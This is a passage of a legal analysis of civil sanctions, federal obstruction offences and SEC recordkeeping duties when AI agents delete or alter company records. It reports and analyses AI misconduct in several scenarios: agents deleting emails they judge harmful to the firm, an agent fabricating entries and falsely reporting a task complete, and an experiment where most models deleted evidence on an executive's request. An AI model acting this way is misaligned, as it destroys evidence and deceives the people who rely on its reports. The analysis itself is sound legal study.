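In the hardest situation, the agent writes in its log that certain emails would harm the company in a lawsuit, then deletes them. If an employee had written that entry, it would be almost perfect evidence of intent. In some versions of these facts, the intent may be traced to a person. If someone had told the agent to "reduce the firm's legal exposure", that person may have wanted a purge without asking for one directly. If someone read the entry while the emails were still recoverable and did nothing, the situation resembles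 *Stratics*.

If nobody gave such an instruction or saw the entry, no person had the intent that the rule's text requires of the party. An adverse inference would still serve its purpose unusually well. The agent deleted emails that it had labelled harmful, so the missing ones were probably worse for the company than the rest. The objection that ascribed intent reveals nothing about the contents is therefore much weaker here. A court that accepted Ayres and Balkin's approach might extend it to such a deletion, on the ground that the deployer chose to give the agent both the emails and the power to delete them.

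A federal judge would more likely stay within the text. The deployer could object that the entry may not describe what caused the deletion, since a model's stated reasons can be unreliable. The judge could avoid deciding that by letting the jury see the log under Rule 37(e)(1) and weigh it with the other evidence. This might damage the deployer's case nearly as much as an adverse inference. The choice between judge and jury also matters, because jurors who read such an entry might find intent where a judge would say the law recognises none.

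### State courts with lower standards

Rule 37(e) applies only in federal courts, and some state courts can order an adverse inference for negligence. New York's highest court confirmed that standard in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* in December 2015, the same month that the federal rule took effect. An aircraft leasing company had sued a Brazilian cargo airline and the investors who controlled it, and the airline had lost emails and other records in computer crashes. In New York, the party seeking sanctions must show that its opponent controlled the evidence and had a duty to preserve it, that the opponent lost it with a "culpable state of mind", which includes ordinary negligence, and that the evidence was relevant.

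The degree of fault still affects what the claimant has to prove. New York courts presume that evidence was relevant if a party destroyed it wilfully, and lower courts have extended this presumption to gross negligence. If the party's fault was ordinary negligence, the claimant has to prove that the evidence was relevant.

A recent New York case would probably have ended differently in federal court. An insurer, Greater New York Mutual, sued its cybersecurity provider, SKOUT, for allegedly missing signs of an attack before hackers locked the insurer's systems with ransomware. SKOUT had lost Slack messages, support tickets and historical alarm data. The judge denied a first motion in 2024 because the parties disputed the facts (New York Supreme Court, *Greater New York Mutual Insurance Company vs. SKOUT Monitoring, LLC*, 2026). After a hearing, he found gross negligence and granted sanctions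 (Weiss, Turner and colleagues, *Court Imposes Spoliation Sanctions Against Cybersecurity Provider That Failed to Preserve Evidence*, 2026). Under Rule 37(e)(2), a finding of gross negligence would not have been enough for an adverse inference.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between large companies, has its own Rule 37(e), which allows severe sanctions for recklessness as well as intent. In *Goldstein v. Denner*, a hedge fund's head trader had set his phone to delete texts after thirty days and never changed the setting, even after receiving a litigation hold. A deployer that let an AI agent keep deleting messages after a hold could face severe sanctions in Delaware without proof that it wanted the messages destroyed.

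The federal rule applies in federal court even when the claim arises under state law. According to Allman, the committee's note bars courts from using state law to decide when the severe measures are available. Two customers with the same claim against the same New York brokerage could therefore face different standards depending on whether they sued in federal or state court.

### The brokerage under both standards

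In federal court, the customer would probably fail to prove that the brokerage intended to deprive them of evidence. The brokerage asked its agent to cut storage costs, an ordinary business purpose, and the agent deleted email across the company. Only 6,000 of the 40,000 emails belonged to the two employees under the hold. A wide purge could have been cover for destroying evidence, but nothing in the facts suggests that it was. The brokerage resembles BrandTotal, which preserved some sources and overlooked another, more than Skanska, which neglected its hold for months.

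The loss of the time stamps also suggests no intent to deprive, because the agent overwrote them on 3,000 order records, most of which had nothing to do with the customer. The firm should expect curative measures for both losses, but not an adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment.

Other facts could change that result. The seven-day snapshots were still available for most of the first week. If an automatic report on day 3 had listed the deleted mailboxes and nobody had read it, the firm would look more careless. If the lawyer handling the lawsuit had read the report and let the snapshots expire, the customer would have a case much like *Stratics*. The firm's statements to the customer after day 12 would matter too, since false statements about lost evidence counted against the defendants in both *Skanska* and *Stratics*.

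In New York state court, the customer would not need any of those facts. The firm controlled the records, had a duty to preserve them, and gave an agent an administrator credential without protecting two mailboxes that its own lawyers had put under a hold. That is at least negligent. If the claim concerns late execution of the customer's own order, the time stamp is clearly relevant, so the judge could tell jurors that they may infer the missing time would have hurt the firm.

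If the judge found only ordinary negligence in the loss of the 1,500 unrecoverable emails, the customer would have to prove that they were relevant, perhaps by showing that the 4,500 recovered ones discuss the order and refer to internal messages nobody can find. The customer would not have to prove this if the judge found gross negligence, and would cite *SKOUT* to argue for that finding. The judge would still have discretion over the sanction, and would be unlikely to strike out the firm's whole defence over an accident when so much other evidence survives.

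## When destroying records is a crime

The three main federal statutes on destroying records all require that a person knew what was happening, and two of them also require that the person meant to interfere with an official matter. Carelessness is never enough for a conviction under these statutes, though it can be enough for an adverse inference in New York's state courts. An AI agent can destroy records without anyone having the knowledge or intent the statutes require.

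### Three federal offences

Congress created all three offences in July 2002, after Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron, destroyed large quantities of the company's documents. They are in sections 1519, 1512(c) and 1520 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code.

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Connection to an official matter | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1519 | Destroying, altering, concealing or falsifying a record, document or tangible object | Knowing, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the matter | A matter within a federal department's or agency's jurisdiction, or a bankruptcy case, even one only contemplated | 20 years |
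| 1512(c)(1) | Destroying, altering or concealing a record, document or other object, or attempting to | Corrupt, with intent to make it unavailable or unreliable for the proceeding | An official proceeding, pending or foreseeable | 20 years |
| 1520 | Failing to keep the papers of a company audit | Knowing and wilful | None | 10 years |

Section 1519 applies earliest, because prosecutors do not have to show that a federal investigation existed or was likely. The Second Circuit held this in 2011 when it upheld the convictions of guards at a private detention centre who had falsified reports about the beating of a detainee. But the section protects the work of federal departments and agencies, so it does not normally apply to a lawsuit between private parties.

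Section 1512(c) can apply to such a lawsuit if it is in federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) explains that an "official proceeding" includes proceedings before a federal court, a grand jury, Congress or a federal agency, though some courts require something more formal than a "mere investigation". Prosecutors used another part of the section against Jon Burge, a Chicago police commander who lied in written answers in a civil case.

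Section 1520 covers only accountants who audit companies that issue securities. The statute requires them to keep their workpapers for five years, and SEC rules extend the period to seven. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent to obstruct. An audit partner who knew that the firm's AI agent was deleting recent workpapers, and knew that this was unlawful, could be guilty even if the only aim was to save storage space.

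### How the Supreme Court has narrowed these statutes

The 2002 offences came too late to apply to Andersen, so prosecutors charged the firm under an older provision, section 1512(b), which punishes anyone who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuades another person to withhold or alter documents needed for an official proceeding. In October 2001, while the SEC was looking into Enron, Andersen's managers repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's document retention policy. One partner, Michael Odom, told a training meeting that it would be "great" if the firm destroyed material under its normal policy and someone sued the next day, because anything of interest would be "gone and irretrievable". Staff then destroyed large numbers of paper and electronic files.

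A jury convicted Arthur Andersen, but Rehnquist (2005), writing for a unanimous Court in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, reversed. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if the firm honestly believed its conduct was lawful. Rehnquist held that people "knowingly ... corruptly" persuade others only if they are conscious of wrongdoing, and that they must have a particular official proceeding in mind. Ordinarily, a manager who tells employees to follow a valid retention policy does nothing wrong, even if the policy exists partly to keep information from the government.

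A company whose AI agent runs an ordinary deletion schedule can rely on the same reasoning. The decision may be less help to a company charged under section 1519, which does not contain the word "corruptly". If managers gave Odom's speech today, and prosecutors proved that the managers wanted to keep the files from the SEC, a conviction under section 1519 would be quite possible.

The Court has also limited what these statutes cover. In 2015 it voted five to four to overturn the section 1519 conviction of John Yates, a fishing boat captain who had his crew throw undersized fish overboard after an officer ordered him to bring them to port. According to SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States*, a "tangible object" in that section is one used to record or preserve information, so a fish does not count. *Fischer v. United States* (Roberts, 2024) dealt with section 1512(c)(2), which punishes anyone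 who "otherwise" obstructs an official proceeding. Prosecutors had used it to charge a man who joined the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Court held that they had to prove the defendant damaged, or tried to damage, the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding, such as records or testimony.

Neither ruling is much help to someone who deletes data, because emails and database entries are records, and the Court confined both statutes more closely to the kind of evidence that Andersen destroyed. *Fischer* also confirms that creating false evidence can violate section 1512(c)(2), so the section could apply when an AI agent makes up a record.

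The meaning of "corruptly" is more open to dispute. The Congressional Research Service quotes Justice Barrett calling it "unsettled", and lists definitions that range from acting with an improper purpose to seeking an unlawful benefit. The Ninth Circuit's *19.5 Obstruction of Justice* (2024), a comment for judges who instruct juries, notes that the court has approved "consciousness of wrongdoing" as a definition while suggesting that it may require prosecutors to prove more than the statute does. Prosecutors in that circuit must also connect the conduct to a specific proceeding that was pending or reasonably foreseeable to the defendant.

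### Committing the offence through an AI agent

Someone who tells an AI agent to delete five named files to keep them from an investigator has destroyed those files, just as if they had pressed the delete key. Who destroyed the files is less clear when the agent chose which ones to delete. Section 2(b) of title 18 addresses this by punishing as a principal anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if that person did it directly. Prosecutors use it against people who work through innocent intermediaries, such as a clerk who files a form without knowing it is false. They do not have to prove anything about the clerk's state of mind, and there is no obvious reason they should have to prove more about software.

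Prosecutors must prove the state of mind of the person behind the agent. If that person avoided finding out what the agent was doing, wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. Drawing on criminal law, the Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so recklessness is not enough.

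An executive who thinks an AI agent is probably deleting subpoenaed files and switches off its activity reports to avoid finding out meets both conditions for wilful blindness, while one who never thinks to read the reports meets neither. Wilful blindness proves only knowledge, so a prosecutor would still need other evidence that the first executive intended to impede the investigation.

That evidence could come from the instructions. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (January 2026) had 16 AI models monitor staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm. In the scenario, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive in the basement, and sends a message that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the agent that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and asks it to delete the employee's messages. Each model ran the scenario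 ten times. Twelve models deleted incriminating messages in at least half of their runs, and seven of them did so every time. The other four never did, and one of those, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

In many runs the models wrote that deletion would shield the firm from criminal liability. Their standing instructions had told them to delete suspicious messages to protect the firm from civil or criminal liability, so these passages are weaker evidence of guilty intent than they appear. Rivasseau had added that purpose after early trials, and it made the models' reasoning much more explicit. In a real case, a prosecutor would use the instructions and the chief executive's request to prove a person's intent, with the agent's text as supporting evidence. The experiment shows that some models would carry out a criminal order, though they may have recognised that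 they were being tested, and companies have since released newer models.

No reported prosecution appears to concern records that an AI agent destroyed. The closest case involves an AI tool that only gave advice. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter lost their jobs at a government contractor on 18 February 2025, and within hours about 96 government databases were deleted. The Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* reports an allegation that Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs about a minute after he deleted one of the databases.

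The indictment included conspiracy to destroy records, but the convictions were for other offences. Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to computer fraud and wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing a firearm, as the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges* reports. Computer fraud fit the facts because the brothers no longer had permission to access the system. A deployer's own AI agent usually has permission to access the deployer's system, so prosecutors would have to rely more on the record-destruction statutes.

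The closest official statement is the Attorney General's memorandum on AI mentioned earlier. Robinson reports that it starts from the position that using AI does not change the elements of an offence.

### How a company commits a crime

Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about illegal railway rebates, federal courts have convicted companies for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. A company can be convicted even if the employee disobeyed instructions, as Hilton Hotels was for an unlawful boycott by a purchasing agent, in a conviction the Ninth Circuit upheld in 1972. A court can generally fine a company up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

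One employee's crime can be enough to convict a company. At Andersen's trial, the judge told jurors they did not have to agree on which employee had committed the crime. Some jurors later told reporters they had settled on an in-house lawyer because of an email in which she suggested changes to a memo.

In a large organisation, however, knowledge is divided among employees, and sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both.

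If an administrator knows that an AI agent is deleting old trading emails, and a company lawyer knows that the SEC has asked for them, then under *Bank of New England* the company arguably knows that it is destroying emails the SEC wants. But section 1519 also requires an intent to impede the SEC, and combining what two people know does not establish that intent if neither of them has it. The First Circuit did accept that a jury could infer wilfulness from a bank's flagrant indifference to its duty to file reports. Such indifference is weaker evidence of a purpose to obstruct, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge even in a civil fraud case.

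An AI agent adds nothing to a company's collective knowledge, because *Bank of New England* combines what employees know and an agent is not an employee. A line in the agent's log becomes the company's knowledge when somebody reads it. Some regulatory offences require no guilty mind, so a company could commit one through software alone, but sections 1519, 1512(c) and 1520 do require one.

### A vague instruction given in the hope of a purge

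An executive hears that the SEC is asking about last year's trades. He tells an AI agent to "tidy up the old trading folders", hoping that it will delete the most damaging files. The agent deletes them.

The agent's deletions satisfy the conduct element through section 2(b), and the contemplated SEC matter is enough for section 1519. If the person who instructed the agent wanted the files gone before the SEC saw them, he had the intent that section 1519 requires. The prosecution's case is weakest on knowledge. He may say that he expected the agent to move the files into an archive. A prosecutor would respond with evidence that he expected deletion, such as an earlier run in which the same instruction emptied another folder.

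The prosecution has to prove the same things when the wording is vague, but proving them is harder. The executive would cite *Andersen* and call the task routine housekeeping. That defence would be credible if the company tidied its folders every January, and much less so if he had never given such an instruction before. Section 1512(c) would be harder to use, because an informal inquiry may not be an official proceeding. But section 1512(c) covers attempts, which section 1519 does not mention. If a formal proceeding was foreseeable, he could therefore be guilty under section 1512(c) even if the agent deleted nothing.

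### An employee who lets the deletion continue

An administrator checks an AI agent's log and sees that the agent is deleting emails the SEC has requested. She could stop it within a minute, but she closes the log and goes home.

She has the necessary knowledge, but the conduct is missing, or at least doubtful. Destroying, altering and concealing are all acts, and criminal courts generally punish a failure to act only when the law imposed a duty to act. Skanska lost a similar argument in civil litigation because Rule 37(e) refers to a failure to take reasonable steps, but sections 1519 and 1512(c) contain no such words. A prosecutor might argue that a subpoena or retention rule created the duty, but it would usually fall on the company, not on her personally. She is not an accomplice either, because an accomplice helps someone else commit a crime and the AI agent has committed none.

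Her intent is also uncertain. She may want the emails gone, or she may fear being blamed for what the agent did. Section 1520 would be easier to apply to an auditor in her position, since it punishes failing to keep papers and requires no intent to obstruct.

Any active step, such as renewing the agent's credential or muting an alert, would put her at much greater risk. If the agent pauses for permission before each batch, clicking "approve" is the missing conduct, and a prosecutor would only have to prove why she clicked.

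### A false record that nobody knows about

An AI agent has to confirm that 500 client files contain a signed form. Twelve do not, so the agent creates entries stating that the forms are there and reports the task complete, and nobody checks.

The conduct element of section 1519 is present, because the section covers false entries, and the files may well concern a matter that a federal agency supervises. But no person knew of the entries or intended them to mislead an agency, so the other elements are missing. Section 1512(c)(2) extends to false evidence under *Fischer*, but it does not apply here because nobody acted corruptly. Even if the agent's log stated that the entries were false, that would not count as a person's knowledge. No employee committed a crime that a court could attribute to the company, and the employees had no knowledge of the entries that a court could combine under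 *Bank of New England*.

This is a gap in the law, because a human clerk who did the same to fool an examiner could go to prison. But an employee who discovers the twelve entries and then sends the files to the SEC as genuine commits a new offence, and in that case a human has the required state of mind.

### The brokerage before and after day 12

On the original facts, nobody at the brokerage has committed any of these crimes. The person who asked the AI agent to cut storage costs wanted to save money. The customer's lawsuit is an official proceeding if it is in federal court, but nobody acted corruptly in relation to it, and nobody intended to obstruct the SEC. Section 1520 does not apply because the firm is not an auditor. Giving the agent an administrator credential may have been reckless, but recklessness is not enough for a conviction.

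That can change on day 12, when someone notices the loss. Suppose a compliance officer, worried about the next SEC examination, fills in the missing times on the 3,000 order records with plausible guesses. Each guess is a knowingly false entry intended to influence the SEC's work, so the officer faces up to 20 years in prison under section 1519. The firm could also be liable, because the officer acted within the job and partly to protect the firm. Under section 2(b), the result would be the same if the officer told the agent to fill in the times.

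Other forms of concealment lead to other offences. Deleting the agent's log to hide the loss from the SEC falls under section 1519. Asking a colleague to delete messages about the incident before the customer's lawyers request them could be corrupt persuasion under section 1512(b), the provision in Andersen's case. A deliberate, material lie to an SEC examiner is punishable by up to five years in prison under a separate statute on false statements, and lying under oath in the lawsuit is perjury. Although nobody wanted the emails deleted, a jury might also treat a cover-up as evidence that someone did.

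Purpose still matters after the records are lost. An employee who hides the incident only from a manager, without thinking of the SEC or the lawsuit, lacks the intent that sections 1519 and 1512 require. Silence alone is generally not an offence under those sections, though it becomes hard to maintain once an examiner or the customer's lawyer asks for the emails. The firm can lawfully try to repair the order records. It makes no false entry if it takes execution times from the exchange's data, marks them as reconstructed and tells the SEC and the customer where they came from.

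## SEC Rule 17a-4 and brokerage records

A brokerage may break SEC Rule 17a-4 if its AI agent destroys records by accident, even though it commits no crime. The rule sets how long a brokerage must keep its records and what kind of system must hold them.

### Which firms and which records

The current text of Rule 17a-4 appears in the eCFR, the federal government's online collection of regulations, as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. The rule applies to brokers and dealers registered with the SEC, some exchange members, and security-based swap dealers that are also brokers. Investment advisers and other swap dealers have similar rules. A firm that gives up its brokerage business must keep its old records until the required retention periods end.

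A companion rule, 17a-3, lists most of the records a brokerage has to create. Rule 17a-4 sets the minimum time the brokerage must keep those records and other documents, such as correspondence.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily records of trades and payments (blotters), ledgers and customer account ledgers | 6 years |
| Order records | 3 years |
| Business communications, including internal ones | 3 years |
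| Written agreements | 3 years |
| Terms on which a customer opened and held an account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Compliance and supervisory manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm |

For the first four rows, the firm must keep the records in an "easily accessible place" for the first two years.

Rule 17a-3 also requires an order record to show when the firm received the order, when the firm entered it and, as far as feasible, when the trade took place. The time stamps that the brokerage's agent discarded were therefore part of the required record, so a compressed copy without them is incomplete.

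The rule covers communications only if they relate to the firm's "business as such". That phrase has been in the rule since 1961, and the SEC has never defined it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. In 2001 the agency said that whether a firm must keep a message depends on its content and audience, not its medium. An email to a customer about a trade clearly counts, but an invitation to lunch presumably doesn't. Some of the brokerage's 40,000 emails must have been unrelated to its business, but the firm can no longer read most of them, so it would struggle to show which ones it was free to delete.

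### Write-once storage or an audit trail

The SEC adopted its conditions for electronic storage in 1997, when optical disks were the usual medium. It required write-once storage, in which nobody can overwrite or erase a record during its retention period. The SEC later accepted software that prevents changes for the whole period, so firms no longer need disks.

Brokerages disliked the write-once requirement. In *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022), the release that amended the rule, the SEC accepts that many firms ran a write-once system only to comply. These systems held static copies that were hard to search. Even SEC staff usually asked for records from a firm's ordinary business systems, and used the write-once copies only when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

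Since May 2023, paragraph (f)(2) has given brokerages a choice. They can still use write-once storage, or they can keep a record in an ordinary business system that maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail for the whole retention period. The trail must include:

1. all changes to the record and deletions of it, or of any part of it;
2. the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it;
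3. "if applicable", the identity of the individual who did so;
4. any other information needed to ensure that the record is authentic and reliable, and to re-create the original.

The fourth item is the hardest to meet because it requires enough information to re-create the original record. A log entry showing that an agent deleted a certain email at 14:03 satisfies the first two items, but nobody can re-create the email from it. A fund distributor asked the SEC to accept a log of changes instead of a copy of every version. The SEC removed a phrase about interim versions from its draft but kept the requirement to re-create the original.

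The audit trail has to cover only the final records that the rules require. For example, a brokerage's system may update its list of the day's trades every few seconds, but the firm needs a trail only for the completed daily record. An AI agent can likewise revise a draft without leaving a trail until the draft becomes a record that the firm must keep.

Several trade associations wanted a looser standard, modelled on the rule for commodity futures, that would have required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted "a specific and testable outcome". Where an AI agent has access to records, a firm or an examiner can test for that outcome by deleting a test record with the agent's credential and then trying to recover the original. Under the looser standard, a firm could have argued that telling its agent not to delete anything was a control.

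### Automated deletions and the word "individual"

The SEC drafted the rule on the assumption that people would make the changes. The draft called for the date and time of "operator entries" and the identity of the individual responsible. National Regulatory Services, a compliance firm, pointed out that the actor would often be "an automated system or process rather than a natural person". In response, the SEC deleted the reference to operator entries and added "if applicable" to the item on identity. It explained that the item on dates and times covers both human-initiated and automated actions.

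The trail must therefore show what an AI agent deleted and when, and the system must be able to re-create the deleted material. The item on identity refers to individuals, and an AI agent is not one. Read literally, the item doesn't require the trail to show which agent acted, what instruction it was following or who started it.

An examiner could try to close this gap by arguing that an employee who approves each batch of deletions is the individual deleting the records. The examiner could also argue, under the fourth item, that an audit trail is unreliable if it cannot distinguish one program's changes from another's. The SEC doesn't appear to have ruled on either argument.

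An audit trail can also mislead when an agent works through an employee's account, because the agent's actions are then recorded under the employee's name. The SEC allows a unique identifier in place of a name, but an account shared by an administrator and an agent does not show which of them acted. The brokerage gave its agent an administrator credential, so a trail might well have attributed all 40,000 deletions to the administrator. A separate account for the agent would have prevented that.

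Write-once storage has a different weakness, which is that it also preserves errors. The system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, but this doesn't check whether the original record was correct. If an agent strips the time stamps from an order record before it reaches the archive, the archive will preserve the defective version for three years.

### Backups, prompt production and outsourcing

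Paragraph (f)(2) also requires firms to protect against system failure. A firm needs either a backup system that meets the same standards and holds a redundant set of records, or some other form of redundancy that ensures at least as much access. The SEC first proposed requiring a backup system, but it allowed other forms of redundancy after Microsoft and others described alternatives, such as storing data across several disks so that it survives the failure of one.

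PocketOS kept its backups in the same volume as its database, which could hardly have met this requirement. But the required redundancy guards mainly against power cuts, disasters and broken hardware. Mirrored servers will both carry out a deletion within moments, so a firm could have excellent redundancy and still lose everything its agent deletes. Protection against the agent has to come from the write-once storage or the audit trail.

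A brokerage can also break the rule without losing any records. Under paragraph (j), it must promptly give the SEC "legible, true, complete, and current" copies of its records, along with the audit trail if there is one. If an agent moves last year's email to cheaper storage that takes a week to search, the firm may be in breach even though nothing was deleted. An executive or an outside party must also sign an undertaking to supply the records if the firm fails to, so agents should not be able to change that person's access.

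Many brokerages store their records with another company, which must file its own undertaking with the SEC. Since the 2022 amendments, a cloud provider may file a narrower version if the brokerage can reach its records without the provider's help. Under paragraph (i)(2), an agreement with an outside entity does not relieve the brokerage of its responsibility for the records. An AI agent is not an outside entity, though its supplier may be. Since a brokerage cannot transfer this responsibility to a company under contract, it can hardly transfer it to software it runs itself.

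### Why a breach needs no intent

Under Rule 17a-4, a firm "must preserve" its records. The rule has no equivalent of the "reasonable steps" standard in Rule 37(e) or the "knowingly" requirement in the criminal statutes. In 2022, the SEC wrote that a firm violates its duties to preserve and produce records if it can't produce them because they are "overwritten or lost". The brokerage's agent overwrote the order records and lost the emails by deleting them.

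State of mind still affects the penalty. The Securities Exchange Act sets three tiers of civil penalty for each act or omission. The lowest tier applies to any violation. The middle tier requires fraud, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement, and the highest also requires substantial losses, a significant risk of them, or a substantial gain. The original maximums for a company were $50,000, $250,000 and $500,000, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled them. The Act doesn't specify whether an agent that deletes 40,000 emails in one run has committed one violation or 40,000, so the SEC would have considerable room to negotiate a settlement.

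A firm's response to a breach also affects the penalty. In September 2024 the SEC found that the investment bank Qatalyst Partners had failed to keep business messages, but imposed no penalty because the bank had reported itself, co-operated and corrected the problem.

Qatalyst was one of many firms in a long enforcement campaign over "off-channel" communications. Employees had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, so their firms had no copies. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to the SEC from the main trade association for US brokerages, counts more than 90 cases and over $2.2 billion in penalties, an average of roughly $24 million per case. Sidley gives a total of over $1.1 billion for the SEC and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, but that may cover only the first large group of settlements, in September 2022,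 which came to about that amount.

These cases are an imperfect guide to what a deletion by an AI agent would cost. They arose under the same paragraph on communications, but the practices had usually gone on for years and often involved supervisors who knew the policy. A single accidental deletion is less blameworthy, but it may leave no copy of an email, whereas many of the unrecorded messages in these cases were still on someone's phone.

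The trade publication AltsWire reports that such enforcement has slowed considerably under the current SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, who described the agency's earlier approach as "not the way a regulator should act".

### The dispute over liability without fault

SIFMA objects that the SEC's enforcement staff applied strict liability and gave firms no credit for good-faith efforts to prevent, detect and limit unrecorded messages. It also cites two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, who had criticised the settlements. Their main complaint was that, apart from breaches of the retention rules, the cases had revealed either no violations or only administrative ones.

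The association also argues that fear of liability makes firms keep far too much. Its evidence is a survey of brokerages and investment advisers, which it sent to the SEC in May 2026. According to SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), 44% of firms had never permanently deleted communications they had decided they did not need to keep, even where they had a document destruction policy. Brokerages reported annual storage costs from $80,000 to about $37 million.

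SIFMA describes the survey as small and informal, and one of its headline figures is wrong. According to the survey, large firms keep 28 million communications on a typical weekday and over a trillion a year, but the daily figure works out to about 7 billion a year. That is still an enormous amount of email. A firm that is afraid to delete any of it will eventually look for a way to cut its storage costs, which makes the brokerage's instruction to its agent easy to understand.

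SIFMA proposed a safe harbour under which a brokerage would not violate the rule on communications if it had established and maintained policies and procedures reasonably designed to comply with the rule. A failure to keep messages would not create a presumption that the policies were inadequate.

However, there are good reasons for liability without fault. The SEC supervises brokerages largely through records that the brokerages create and store. When messages are missing, nobody can tell whether they would have revealed misconduct, so the fact that the cases uncovered no other violations proves little. A firm also controls the evidence of why a record disappeared. If the SEC had to prove fault, it would depend on the firm's own account, and the firms with the worst logs would be the hardest to hold responsible. AI agents worsen this problem because it may be impossible to establish afterwards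 why an agent deleted something.

SIFMA's complaint about credit for good faith is stronger than its case for a safe harbour. The SEC could treat every loss of records as a breach and still reduce the penalty for a firm that had taken real care. SIFMA says the enforcement staff did not do this for precautions taken before the breach. A safe harbour would go much further, because a careful firm would not have broken the rule at all, however much it had lost.

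The proposed text would help the brokerage little because it protects only communications, so the firm would remain liable for the 3,000 order records. For the emails, the firm would have to argue that its procedures were reasonably designed, even though they let an agent with an administrator credential work on the only copies, with snapshots that expired after seven days.

### Whether prompts and outputs are records

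SIFMA also wants the SEC to confirm that brokerages need not keep what employees type into AI tools or what the tools produce. It argues that these inputs and outputs are not communications, because they do not pass between natural persons and are not sent to or received from customers, investors or other firms.

The present rule doesn't make that distinction. It covers "all communications" that the firm sends or receives, including internal memoranda, if they relate to its business as such, and it does not mention natural persons. The SEC's 2001 statement about content and audience supports arguments both for and against keeping prompts. A prompt may discuss a customer's trades in detail, which favours keeping it, but its only audience is software. The industry evidently does not consider the matter settled. SIFMA reports that firms are consulting outside lawyers about AI-generated documents,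 and that at one firm senior leaders sometimes spend 10–15% of their time on generative AI issues.

Whether AI-generated text is a business communication often depends on how it is used. If an employee pastes a model's paragraph into an email to a customer about an investment, the email is a business communication no matter who wrote the words. The same should be true when an AI agent sends the email itself, since the firm is still the sender. If a trader tells an agent to buy 500 shares for a customer, Rule 17a-3 requires a record of the order, whether or not the prompt is also a communication.

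The harder cases involve text that stays inside the firm, such as an analyst's questions to a model about a company or one agent's messages to another. A cautious brokerage would keep this text for three years, which adds to the over-retention SIFMA complains about. FINRA advises firms to consider tracking what their AI agents do, but that advice does not make the logs required records.

SIFMA's proposed wording could exclude more than employees' experiments with chatbots. It would cover a message to a customer only if the person who sent it for the brokerage had to be registered with the firm. An AI agent isn't registered, so an email that it wrote and sent to a customer by itself might fall outside the rule. In its 2026 letter, SIFMA also suggested limiting the rule's coverage of internal communications to those between natural persons, which would exclude "bot-generated content". Under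 that change, a brokerage would not have to keep an agent's message telling the compliance department that it had deleted emails.

The instruction to cut storage costs is probably still not a required record, because it concerns the firm's computers more than its securities business. But the brokerage has to keep it as evidence for the customer's lawsuit.

### The reform proposals

Atkins told a House committee that the SEC was examining what it expects of firms that communicate digitally, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In July 2026 the agency published an agenda that included changes to the recordkeeping rules for brokerages and for investment advisers, both marked as deregulatory. The brokerage item is meant to clarify the "business as such" standard, according to the law firm Proskauer. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC might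 remove the phrase, and that the agenda scheduled both proposals for October.

As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have issued either recordkeeping proposal. The proposals may simply be late, since dates on the SEC's agenda are only estimates. A proposal on executive pay also had an October date, and the SEC's rulemaking index already lists it as a proposed rule.

Even if the SEC proposed a new rule soon, firms' duties would take time to change. The SEC proposed the audit-trail alternative in November 2021, and the compliance date was about 18 months later. The published agenda item concerns which communications a firm has to keep. Nothing in it indicates that the SEC will drop the duty to protect those records from deletion or adopt SIFMA's safe harbour, though a proposal could do either. Until a new rule takes effect, the current rule applies to any records that an AI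 agent deletes.

### The brokerage with and without an archive

If the mail and order systems held the brokerage's only copies, apart from the seven-day snapshots, the firm was in breach before the agent ran. An administrator could permanently erase an email, so the storage was not write-once, and no audit trail would have let anyone re-create the original. The snapshots did not meet the rule either, because they lasted a week and the rule requires three years.

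The agent's run added further breaches. The brokerage lost every business email among the 40,000, and the order records no longer contain the times that Rule 17a-3 requires. The firm recovered 4,500 emails from recipients, which largely resolves their loss under Rule 37(e) but not under Rule 17a-4, because the firm had a continuous duty to preserve its own records. The recovered copies help it answer the SEC's requests and argue for a lower penalty, but they do not undo the breach. The other 34,000 emails, which nobody had a reason to look for in the lawsuit, now matter as much as the 6,000 under the hold.

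The exchange may be able to supply execution times, but it probably can't supply the time each customer's order reached the firm. Without that time, nobody can calculate how long the customer waited.

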